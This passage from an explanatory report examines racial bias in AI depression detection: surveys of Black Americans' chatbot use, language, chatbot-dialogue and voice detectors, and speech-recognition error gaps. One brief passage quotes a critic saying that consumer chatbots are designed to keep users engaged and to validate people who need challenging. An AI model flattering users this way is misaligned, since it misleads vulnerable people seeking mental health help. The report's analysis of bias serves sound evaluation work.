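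In a survey by Word In Black, a group of Black news publishers, about four in ten respondents used AI for mental health advice, as Gore (2026) reports in *Black Adults Turn to AI for Mental Health Support, Survey Finds*. That is nearly twice KFF's estimate of 21%. The survey questioned 764 Black adults between 31 July and 4 September 2026, according to BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health*. The difference is likely due in part to recruitment. Newspapers such as the St. Louis American invited any Black adult to take a survey on AI and mental health, and people who use AI for mental health advice had more reason to respond. KFF recruited most of its respondents from a panel chosen by random sampling, so its figure is the better national estimate.

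The gap may be wider among young people, but the evidence is weaker. Word In Black's *The Algorithm May Not See You* (2026) describes a RAND survey in which Black youth were about five times as likely as White youth to seek mental health advice from a chatbot at least monthly. Only 95 of the 1,009 respondents were Black, and the researchers cautioned that the sample for this comparison was small.

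Despite heavy use of AI, many respondents to the Word In Black survey doubted that it understands Black experiences. Gore's earlier article on the survey describes fear of racial bias and difficulty getting care as reasons for turning to AI. The civil rights organisation NAACP has warned that AI could widen health disparities without better access, training and equitable design (San Bernardino American News, *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities*, 2026).

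Some evidence supports the fear of bias, though more in treatment than in diagnosis. In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), researchers gave four language models ten psychiatric cases, each in three versions that left out the patient's race, implied that the patient was African American, or stated it. The models often proposed inferior treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black, but their diagnoses changed little. Lutton reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that the bias was greatest for schizophrenia, not depression.

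The small effect on diagnosis is mildly reassuring, but the models read prepared case descriptions rather than patients' own words. Ten cases are also far too few to estimate sensitivity, and companies have since released newer models. The treatment finding also matters for early release because a chatbot that recognised depression equally well in everyone could still give Black users worse advice about what to do next.

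Some critics have commercial interests too. Kamal Grewal, who created an AI product for therapists, told Word In Black that consumer chatbots are designed to keep users engaged and tend to validate people who may need a clinician to challenge them. Grewal's company could benefit if people preferred tools that work through therapists, but the criticism may still be correct.

### What monitoring misses

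Heavy use strengthens the case for checking tools that people already rely on, but the usual check has a serious flaw. Clinics normally assess only the people a tool flags, so they can calculate its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity, which also requires assessing people who screened negative.

Suppose a clinic uses a tool on 1,000 Black patients. The table shows two hypothetical scenarios. The tool misses half of the depressed patients in one and a fifth in the other. Specificity is 80% in both.

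| | 150 depressed, 50% sensitivity | 100 depressed, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and depressed | 75 | 80 |
| Flagged but not depressed | 170 | 180 |
| Total flagged | 245 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 31% |
| Depressed but not flagged | 75 | 20 |

The clinic would see almost the same results in both columns, with about a quarter of patients flagged and depression confirmed in 31% of those flagged. But the tool misses 75 depressed people in the first column and 20 in the second. Its lower sensitivity in the first column is hard to notice because depression is more common there, so it still finds about as many cases.

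A comparison by race could be just as misleading. If the clinic's Black patients matched the first column and its White patients the second, a report would show equal predictive value for both groups, and the developer might conclude that the tool was fair. More data of the same kind would only make the two 31% figures more precise.

Comparing a tool's results with doctors' later diagnoses costs little, but it is only a partial check. Records that miss depression more often in Black patients than in others make the tool look better than it is.

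Developers of consumer chatbots may know even less. KFF found that only 42% of people who used AI for mental health information or advice followed up with a mental health professional. Even when they did, the developer would not normally learn the outcome. If a chatbot wrongly told someone that their exhaustion did not sound like depression, there might be no record of the mistake.

Bias can last for years in a tool that many organisations use. KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) features the physician Ziad Obermeyer, whose research showed that a widely used algorithm for managing patients underestimated the health needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues could detect this because they had health records for patients at every level of predicted risk, including those the algorithm had not selected for extra help. Supporters of early release can fairly cite this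 as a success for checking tools in use. But the researchers found the bias after the algorithm had been widely adopted, and they needed data that ordinary follow-up of flagged patients would not have provided.

### Assessing people the tool did not flag

The remedy is to choose some of the patients who screen negative at random and give them the same clinical interview as those who screen positive. Suppose the clinic interviews a fifth of them. In the first case that means 151 people, of whom about 15 would turn out to be depressed. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 75 missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity is

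75 ÷ (75 + 75) = 50%.

In the second case, the clinic would interview 148 people with negative results and find depression in about 4, which implies 20 missed cases and a sensitivity of 80%. These interviews would reveal a difference that the clinic could not have found even by assessing every patient with a positive result.

The estimates are still rough. Allowing only for chance in who gets an interview, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would be about 39% to 62% in the first case and about 62% to 91% in the second. A smaller check could easily be useless. If the clinic interviewed 5% of the patients who screened negative, it would expect to find about four depressed people in the first case and one in the second, too few to tell the two cases apart with any confidence.

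The random check adds a lot of work for a clinic that is already short of staff. In the first case, the clinic has 245 flagged patients to assess, and the check adds 151 interviews, an increase of about 60%. It takes roughly ten interviews to find each depressed person who screened negative, compared with about three for each one who screened positive. The extra interviews find 15 people with missed depression, who could now be offered care. But someone who puts treatment first could reasonably want those hours for patients whose depression doctors already know about.

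The clinic can reduce the cost somewhat by interviewing a larger share of the patients who scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are likely to be more common. It then has to weight each interviewed patient by one divided by their chance of selection. It still has to interview some of the lowest scorers, because the tool's worst errors could be among them if some Black patients understate all their symptoms.

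Refusals are harder to deal with. Suppose half of the depressed patients chosen for an interview decline, while everyone else agrees. In the first scenario, the clinic would find seven or eight cases instead of 15 and would estimate the tool's sensitivity at roughly 65% when it is actually 50%. If mistrust or stigma made depressed Black patients especially likely to refuse, the check would understate the gap it was meant to measure.

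Early release is much easier to defend when a developer has paid for these interviews in advance and decided what result would lead it to change or withdraw the tool. Otherwise, the patients harmed by low sensitivity are those the tool has missed without anyone knowing, so they can't complain about the error.

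## Do detectors that read text work less well for Black Americans?

Some detectors clearly work less well for Black Americans. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on equal numbers of Black and White Facebook users. The detectors were much worse at predicting depression in the Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. Research on Twitter suggests the same but is harder to interpret. In 2026 a detector that reads chatbot conversations reached much higher accuracy, but its developers did not report results by race.

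### Facebook posts

Rai and colleagues recruited people through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants stated their race, which the Twitter research had guessed from people's writing, and gave access to their Facebook status updates. They also filled in the PHQ-9, so they did not need a diagnosis to count as depressed. The researchers matched Black and White participants on age and gender, which left 434 people in each group. Women made up 76% of the matched sample.

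Earlier research linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, describes the link as fairly weak but well replicated. It cites a meta-analysis suggesting the link is equally present across ages and genders, and in both speech and writing.

Rai and her co-authors found the same link in their full sample. People with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" and negative words such as "hate" more often, and people with lower scores used "we" and "our" more often. But use of "I" rose with depression only among White participants, and was about the same at every level of depression among Black participants.

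Black participants used "I" more often than White participants, and their use of it varied about as much from person to person. A lack of variation therefore does not explain why their use of "I" was not linked to depression. A detector that relied on "I" alone would have given Black participants higher scores on average without separating those with depression from the rest.

The researchers next used topic modelling, a method that groups words which tend to appear together. They found 23 negative topics that were related to PHQ-9 scores in the whole sample. For five of these, the relationship differed by race:

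- not belonging ("weirdo", "creep", "belong")
- self-criticism ("mess", "wreck")
- worthlessness ("worthless", "crap")
- being an anxious outsider ("terrified", "shy", "misunderstood")
- despair ("begging", "knees", "hollow")

White participants wrote more about each of these topics the more depressed they were, but Black participants did not. The other 18 topics showed no significant racial difference. Some of them may work equally well in both groups, but this result does not prove that they do.

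Finally, the researchers trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from single words, short phrases, word categories and topics. They trained one model on White participants and another on Black participants, using similar amounts of text, and tested each model on people from both groups who weren't in its training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation (*r*) | Variation in scores explained (*r*²) |
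|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | White participants | 0.392 | 15.4% |
| White participants | Black participants | 0.132 | 1.7% |
| Black participants | White participants | 0.204 | 4.2% |
| Black participants | Black participants | 0.126 | 1.6% |

The correlation, *r*, measures how closely the predictions follow the real scores, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), which helped fund the study, described the language markers as around three times more predictive for White people. That matches the ratio of the correlations for the White-trained model, but the model accounts for about nine times as much of the variation in scores among White people as among Black people.

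A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the White-trained model is about 0.31 to 0.47 among White participants and 0.04 to 0.22 among Black participants. The Black-trained model also did better on White participants, but that difference (0.204 versus 0.126) could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

The researchers repeated the test using BERT, an older language model that represents words by their context. The White-trained version had a correlation of 0.347 among White participants and 0.104 among Black participants. The Black-trained version had correlations of 0.161 and 0.058, and the 0.058 was not significantly different from zero.

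### Too weak to screen anyone

Even the best of these results is too weak for screening individuals. Suppose a clinic uses the White-trained model to flag the fifth of each group with the highest predicted scores, hoping to find the fifth with the highest PHQ-9 scores. If predictions and scores follow bell curves, the clinic will find about 38% of the highest-scoring White people and 25% of the highest-scoring Black people, compared with 20% if it chose people at random.

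The model is a poor detector for White participants and nearly useless for Black participants. Its predictions for White participants would typically be only 8% closer to the real scores than if it had guessed the White average for everyone. For Black participants, the improvement would be less than 1%.

Public health officials are also considering using these detectors to search social media for spikes in depression across a population. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average over thousands of people, so a weak sign can still be useful. But if Black people's posts hardly change with depression, a spike among Black residents would hardly change the average. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts* quotes the researcher Munmun De Choudhury, who sees "profound public health implications" if such programs miss depression in a large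 part of the population.

### Why Black participants' posts were less predictive

An unrepresentative training sample cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better on them. A shortage of data could still be a cause. Data from about 350 people is enough for a model to learn only the most obvious signs of depression, and White participants' posts may have had more obvious signs. If the signs in Black people's posts are subtler or more varied, a model would need many more examples to detect them. When Aguirre and colleagues gradually enlarged their Twitter training data, accuracy for people of colour kept improving, even after they had no more people of colour to add and were adding only White users.

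Errors in the PHQ-9 scores would also weaken the correlation, since software cannot predict the random part of a score. The observed correlation equals the correlation with error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If posts revealed depression equally well in both groups, the PHQ-9's reliability among Black participants would have to be (0.132 ÷ 0.392)², or about 11%, of its reliability among White participants. That is very unlikely, because in the tests of measurement invariance, answers to the PHQ-9 items were about equally closely related to depression in both groups.

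Those tests could not rule out that Black respondents understate all their symptoms to a similar degree. But if every Black participant's score were, say, three points too low, the correlation would not change. Such an error would affect who scores above the cut-off, but it could not have produced the gap in the table.

Stigma about posting is a more plausible explanation. Rai and colleagues cite research suggesting that depressed people hold back negative emotions when those around them disapprove of mental illness. Someone might answer a private questionnaire honestly but keep any sign of sadness off Facebook, where relatives and coworkers can see it. A model would then have little to learn from, whichever group's posts it was trained on.

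Some evidence suggests that the topic people write about affects which signs of depression appear in their writing. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) asked 457 American students to write for three minutes about the saddest or happiest experience they could think of. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more often in the sad stories (*r* = 0.15), but not in the happy ones (*r* = −0.05). If Black users post less about painful experiences on Facebook, their use of "I" could be linked to depression in a diary but not in their posts. Only 46 of the students were Black, too few to show whether the pattern differs by race.

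Black people with depression may also show it through signs that the researchers did not measure, such as other kinds of words or, in speech, tone and pace. Words about anxiety may be one such sign. In Twitter data, Aguirre and colleagues found that negative emotion words distinguished depressed users from controls only among White people. In MULTITASK, the larger collection, words about anxiety distinguished them among men and women of colour as well. In CLPsych, the smaller one, this held only for men, so developers could not yet rely on it.

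"I" may also mean different things to Black and White Americans. Rai and colleagues suggest that White Americans tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this view with one that centres on their ties to others. The usual theory, that depressed people say "I" more because they dwell on themselves, may therefore apply less to Black Americans. This is still speculation, because the study did not measure how participants saw themselves.

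Software can also misread the emotion in some Black Americans' writing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion-recognition models on 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. About half had many features of the dialect African American Vernacular English, and only African American speakers of the dialect judged the emotion in those tweets. Among tweets without anger, the popular model SpanEmo wrongly detected it in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others.

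The models relied more on swear words to detect anger than speakers of the dialect did. But only three people judged the dialect tweets, the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and many Black Americans do not write in the dialect. If a depression detector treated anger as a sign of depression, mistaking swearing for anger would cause false alarms rather than missed cases.

Misreading of this kind could help explain why the White-trained model did badly on Black participants. It is a weaker explanation for the Black-trained model's poor results, because that model could learn from scratch what individual words meant in Black participants' posts.

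The most likely explanations therefore seem to be stigma and signs of depression that detectors don't measure, perhaps combined with too little data to find those signs. Researchers could distinguish between the two by comparing what the same people write in public and in private. If private writing predicts depression equally well in both groups, the problem lies in what people choose to post; otherwise, detectors need to look for different signs.

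*Data-Driven Approaches to Building Equitable Language-Based Mental Health Assessments* (Steven, 2025) describes a planned study that could compare how well detectors work across racial groups. It would recruit 1,600 adults aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of White, Black, Latino and Asian participants. They would write about their mood, motivation and sleep and complete the PHQ-8, then do both again three weeks later. The researchers would also collect participants' social media posts. They expect the detectors to be less sensitive for all three minority groups than for White participants.

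### Twitter posts

The Twitter study by Aguirre and colleagues gives some support to the Facebook result, using another platform and another label, a diagnosis that users had announced themselves. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (*s*) and positive predictive value (*p*) as

F1 = 2*sp* ÷ (*s* + *p*).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The last column shows the results of training the detector on equal numbers from each of the four groups.

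| | CLPsych | MULTITASK | MULTITASK, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The detector's score was far lower for women of colour than for any other group in CLPsych, but in MULTITASK it was far lower for men of colour and highest for women of colour. A stable difference in how men and women write would not easily explain this reversal, especially because the two collections overlap. The more likely reason is that the collections contained few people of colour, so the scores depended heavily on which individuals were included.

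The groups are also too broad to show whether the detectors work less well for Black Americans. The researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Asian users because there were too few of each, so a low score for people of colour could come mainly from Hispanic or Asian users.

The way the researchers inferred race from users' wording also raises doubts. For the main results, they kept only people whose race the software inferred with more than 95% confidence. This would tend to leave out Black users who wrote differently from most Black users in the software's training data. When the researchers tried two other methods, people of colour still generally had lower scores, but the gap was smaller.

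One of those methods guessed race from the names of 622 CLPsych users instead of their words. By that method, Black users were over-represented in CLPsych and White users under-represented, the opposite of what critics usually say about such collections. Guessing from names also produces errors, and Hispanic users were scarce by every method. Still, any claim about how many Black people are in a Twitter collection depends on how someone guessed their race.

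Training the detector on equal numbers of each group narrowed the gap between White men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, mainly because the detector got worse for White men. Their score fell by 0.15, while the score for men of colour rose by only 0.03.

The Twitter and Facebook studies agree most closely on word use. In MULTITASK, depressed users used first-person pronouns more than controls in every group except men of colour, the only group for which the detector worked badly. But Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together, which could have hidden a difference, because in the Facebook study "I" became more common with depression and "we" less common.

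Detectors trained on CLPsych also work badly on English-speaking users in some other countries. In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that one such detector identified 53% of depressed users in the United States but only 13% in Nigeria (2 of 15 people) and 10% in India. Some users in these countries also mixed English with other languages, which Black Americans rarely do. The result shows that a detector can fail on a new population, but it is weak evidence about racial differences within the United States.

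### Answers to direct questions

The racial pattern was different when people answered a question instead of posting whatever they liked. In *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022) used 2,607 survey answers in which people described the biggest source of stress in their lives. The researchers trained language models to predict from these answers whether each person had depressive symptoms on a questionnaire. The models were most accurate for Latinx participants and least accurate for Asian American participants.

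This partly contradicts the Facebook result, since the main gap was not between Black and White participants. It may also fit the idea that the problem lies in what people post, because a direct question gives everyone the same reason to write about their troubles. But the final test used only about a tenth of the answers, some 260 across all groups, so it could have missed a moderate gap between Black and White participants.

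The content of the answers still differed by race. Black participants mentioned neighbours, government programmes and religion more than others did, and White participants used more words such as "therapist", "yoga" and "cope". A detector that learned to treat "therapist" as a sign of depression would be more likely to miss people who had never had treatment. Black Americans with depression are treated less often, so the detector would probably miss more of them.

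Detectors tend to be more accurate when the person whose words they analyze has been asked about mood. In the meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, accuracy was 84% on structured clinical interviews and 70% on open conversations between patients and therapists. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) examines bias in detectors that read interview transcripts.

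### Conversations with chatbots

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of newer detectors as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

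*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for a detector that reads conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers studied 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 before they started using Ash. They adapted an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate each person's score from their first week of messages, then tested it on 422 users kept out of training.

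The correlation between estimated and real scores was 0.67, so the estimates explained 45% of the variation, about three times as much as the best Facebook model explained among White participants. Ash users often describe their mood and sleep in detail, and someone who says they have barely slept for two weeks has almost answered a PHQ-9 item. The newer model can also follow a long conversation instead of counting words. Both differences could improve the estimates for Black users as well.

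It is unknown whether the detector works equally well for Black users, because Tieleman and colleagues report neither the users' race nor any results by race in the paper or its appendices. They cite the Facebook study and say that screening whole populations would require reporting accuracy by subgroup. All seven work for and own shares in Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company keeps the conversations and code private, so outsiders cannot test whether the detector's accuracy differs by race.

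The 422 test users might include too few Black users to estimate accuracy for them separately. If 13% were Black, as in the adult population, there would be about 55 Black users. Only about 11 of those would have scored below 10, and the estimate of specificity would depend on them alone.

The test sample was also unusual, since about four in five users had scores of 10 or more. At that cut-off, the detector had 92% sensitivity and 64% specificity, and 91% of the people it flagged had scores that high. But a program that flagged everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. If the detector kept the same sensitivity and specificity among Black adults in general, about 8% of whom score 10 or more, only 18% of those it flagged would have scores that high.

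The detector's sensitivity was high among Ash users but could be lower in other groups. When a conversation contains little evidence about depression, software trained to minimise its errors guesses close to the average score. The average among Ash users was 16, well above the cut-off of 10, so the detector flags users when it has little evidence about them. It flagged 10 of the 29 test users who had almost no symptoms, but missed only 2 of the 127 with severe symptoms.

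In the general population, where the average score is well below 10, a detector trained in the same way would not flag people whose messages gave it little information. If Black users' messages reveal less about their depression than White users' messages do, this would mostly cause false alarms among Ash users, and sensitivity for Black users could look excellent. In general screening, it would cause missed cases. A subgroup test therefore has to use people like those the detector will screen.

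Everyday conversations with a chatbot reveal much less. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who also completed the PHQ-8. People who scored 10 or more used "I", "me" and "my" 31 times per 1,000 words, compared with 25 for the others. A larger share of their conversations was about mental health, but that share was still under 6%.

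The best detector had an AUC of 0.591, only slightly better than guessing. It flagged about 279 people, including 95 of the 195 who scored 10 or more. Flagging the same number at random would have found about 71. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the detector is not good enough for screening.

Sehgal and his co-authors' best detector used word categories and a simple statistical model, and they had far fewer people to train it on. A modern language model might detect depression better from the same conversations. The difference between 0.88 and 0.591 therefore does not show that ChatGPT users hide their depression better than Ash users.

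Sehgal and colleagues also had only 71 Black participants, some of whom may have been British or Canadian. Of the 71, 12 scored 10 or more. The paper and its appendices give no accuracy figures by race. If the detector had found 6 of the 12, its sensitivity for Black participants could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

The overall AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 195 people who scored 10 or more with each of the 571 who scored lower. Both people are Black in only 708 of these 111,345 pairs, or 0.6%. If the detector had ranked Black participants against one another no better than chance, the effect on the overall AUC would have been too small to notice.

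Publishing a separate AUC for Black users would help but would not be enough, because models with similar AUCs can flag and miss very different numbers of people. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models rate 189 interviews, with different instructions and scoring methods, and compared the ratings with participants' PHQ-8 scores. Two of the models, in their typical set-ups, had almost the same AUC, at 0.81 and 0.80. Per 100 people, one would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The other would flag 80 and miss 1.

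The two models ranked people about equally well, but one gave much higher scores to everyone. Similarly, a single detector could score Black users a few points lower than equally depressed White users. It could then have the same AUC in both groups and still miss many more depressed Black users at a shared cut-off.

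## Do detectors that use speech, phones and health records work less well?

The evidence of racial bias is weaker for detectors that use speech, phone data or health records than for those that use Facebook posts. One commercial voice tool was about as accurate for Black participants as for White ones. A phone-based detector could not identify which Black participants were depressed, but it did little better for participants as a whole. In a study that used health records to predict suicide attempts, too few Black patients had attempted suicide for the results by race to be reliable.

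These studies are hard to compare because some measured ranking, some calibration and some accuracy at a cut-off.

### The sound of depression

Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer. Speech detectors measure these differences as numbers called acoustic features. Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, measured pitch, speaking rate, silences, the delay before each answer, and the balance of low and high frequencies in the voice.

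The recordings came from interviews with a virtual interviewer named Ellie. The researchers tried three types of model, each with five sets of features. The best of the 15 combinations was right for 82% of people, and the others were right for 64% to 72%. Labelling everyone as not depressed would have been right for about two-thirds. Picking the best of 15 results also tends to overstate how well a method works, because some results will be high by luck.

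Accent and dialect affect rhythm, pitch and pronunciation too, so a detector could mistake a way of speaking for a sign of depression. This is more likely if the detector learns to recognise individual voices. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on recordings from the same interview project. Accuracy was much higher when the same people appeared in the training and test data than when the speakers were new, because the models had partly learned to identify speakers instead of depression.

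A detector used in a clinic scores patients whose voices were not in its training data. If that data included only a few Black speakers, the detector might score a Black patient by how much they sound like those few, whether or not the patient is depressed. Yeh and colleagues did not test this, but their result makes it plausible.

### Speech recognition errors

Some tools analyse words as well as sound, including the one that Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) evaluated in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. These tools normally need speech recognition software to turn recordings into text, and that software makes more mistakes with Black speakers.

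In 2020, Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on 73 Black and 42 White speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the White speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so it came from how the software handled pronunciation, not from vocabulary or grammar.

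Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Of seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine systems. The table shows five of the systems, with 95% confidence intervals.

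| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% (40.9 to 42.3) | 26.3% (25.5 to 27.2) |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% (17.4 to 20.0) | 10.5% (9.1 to 11.6) |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% (9.6 to 10.8) | 9.4% (8.2 to 10.6) |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% (11.4 to 12.9) | 7.6% (6.2 to 8.9) |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% (8.1 to 8.7) | 2.8% (2.6 to 3.1) |

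Whisper-large-v3 was the only one of the nine speech recognition systems without a clear difference between Black and White speakers. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, a larger ratio than in 2020. But it made far fewer errors overall. In a 200-word answer, it would get about 17 words wrong for a Black speaker and 6 for a White speaker, compared with 70 and 38 at the average error rates of 2020.

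Patients talk to a clinician, and conversation is harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five small or older systems on conversations in African American English and found error rates of 28.5% to 56.4%. All five made more errors when speakers left out a form of "to be", as in "she tired". Newer systems would probably do better on the same recordings.

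None of these studies measured depression, so they show only how bias could arise. A detector might work despite many wrong words if the informative ones were correct. If errors removed signs of depression at random, the detector would have less information and would tend to give Black speakers scores closer to the average.

Transcription errors can also affect features that seem to be based only on sound. Estevez and colleagues calculated speaking rate by counting the syllables in an automatic transcript. If the software left out some of a Black speaker's words, the person would seem to talk more slowly than they did. A detector that treated slow speech as a sign of depression would then produce false alarms rather than missed cases.

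### A commercial voice tool tested by race

Kintsugi Voice, a tool from a California company, avoids transcription errors because it does not analyze words. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues asked adults in the United States and Canada "How was your day?", recorded at least 25 seconds of each reply, and had the participants complete the PHQ-9. The researchers trained the tool on 10,442 people and tested it on another 4,456, of whom 9.4%, or about 420, were Black.

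For each person, the tool either detects signs of depression, does not detect them, or returns an inconclusive result. The analysis below compares the tool's results with whether each person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and excludes the 920 people whose results were inconclusive.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 72.4% (64.0 to 79.8) | 70.7% (67.7 to 73.5) |
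| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 75.9% (69.3 to 81.7) | 72.8% (70.0 to 75.4) |

There is no sign that the tool, at its cut-offs, misses a larger share of depressed Black people than of depressed White people. Going by the published percentages, it missed about 37 of the roughly 134 Black participants who had high scores and received a verdict. Because these numbers are small, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points lower for Black people than for White people to 10 points higher. A large gap is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a modest one.

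A tool could also be unfair by failing to give Black people a result more often than White people. The *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) give the racial mix of the 920 people who got no result, which works out to about 22% of the Black participants and 20% of the White participants. That difference is too small to suggest a problem.

The gap between men and women was much larger. Sensitivity was 59.3% for men and 74.0% for women, while specificity was 83.9% for men and 68.9% for women. This pattern is consistent with the tool giving men lower scores and applying the same cut-offs to everyone. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate masculine voices with a lower chance of depression because depression is less common among men. They did not report results for Black men and Black women separately, so sensitivity for Black men could be low despite the figure of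 72.4%.

These results complicate the argument that under-representation causes missed cases. Men made up 27% of the training sample and the tool worked less well for them, but Black people made up 9% and it worked about as well for them as for White people. The number of people from a group may matter more than their share of the sample, since 9% of this sample is about 980 Black participants, more than twice as many as in the Facebook study.

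The study has other limitations. It used PHQ-9 scores both to train the tool and to test it, so any errors the PHQ-9 makes with Black respondents would not show up. The participants were a convenience sample, recruited through social media advertisements and paid $5, and just over 45% had high scores. The researchers also discarded 31% of the recordings from otherwise eligible people because the audio was unusable. If they discarded more from Black participants with cheaper phones or noisier homes, the tool could work less well in practice than the table shows.

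The US National Science Foundation funded the research through grants to Kintsugi. Three of the five researchers worked for the company and owned shares in it, and the company controlled the data and the decision to publish. The finding of no racial gap was also in the company's interest, so an independent test would be valuable.

### What became of Kintsugi Voice

Kintsugi spent four years preparing to seek authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the agency, company founder Grace Chang describes one meeting a year from 2022 to 2025. She also described a newer study that compared the tool with clinical interviews.

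In the slides, Chang made much the same argument as supporters of early release. Even if the tool gave no verdict for 35% of patients, it would be a large improvement on current practice, in which fewer than 4% of primary care visits include screening. This argument assumes that the patients without a verdict are spread fairly across racial groups. If the tool gave no verdict for half of Black patients and a quarter of White patients, Black patients would gain less from it, even if it were equally sensitive for patients in both groups who received a verdict.

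The company has since closed its commercial business and released its work for anyone to use, as Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article from a regulatory consultancy, says that the company never filed an application with the FDA, but Chang's slides refer to a submission.

*Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* describes the newer model that Kintsugi released, which its developers built from an English-only version of Whisper-small using recordings from about 35,000 people. Ginjala and colleagues found that the standard Whisper-small made nearly twice as many errors transcribing Black speakers as White speakers. Kintsugi's model may not have inherited this weakness, because it does not transcribe speech and its developers retrained it to estimate depression. But the finding is a specific reason to test the model on Black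 speakers.

Such a test should now be easier because the company released the test participants' scores, questionnaire results and demographic details, though it could not publish the recordings. Other researchers can use these data to try different cut-offs and, where the demographic details are sufficient, compare groups.

Voice tools for depression have remained in use since Kintsugi closed. Canary Speech (2026) lists a product for American clinics that screens adults for major depression using at least 40 seconds of conversation.

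### Ranking and calibration in another voice tool

A tool can be equally accurate across groups at a cut-off without predicting risk equally accurately. Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction from voice*, examined both kinds of accuracy for a tool that analyses people's words and the sound of their voices as they read aloud and talk about their mood.

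The test included 1,086 White participants and 404 others. The tool ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.850 for White participants and 0.840 for the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. The rates of correct and incorrect flags differed by only about 2 percentage points.

The calibration results are less clear. The average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency was 5.5 percentage points larger in one racial group than in the other. This was the largest difference among the researchers' seven comparisons for depression, which included sex, age and accent. They still consider the racial difference minimal, because a broader measure that combines ranking and calibration hardly differed. The difference in calibration may be partly noise, since observed frequencies vary more in small groups.

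These results are only indirect evidence about Black Americans, because the 404 people include everyone who was not White, and about two-fifths of all participants tested had British accents. Five of the six researchers worked for thymia, the London company that developed the tool.

### Behaviour recorded by smartphones

A phone can record where its owner goes, when they unlock the screen and roughly when they sleep. Depression can change all of these, for example by keeping someone at home or awake at night, but so can a person's job, income and neighbourhood.

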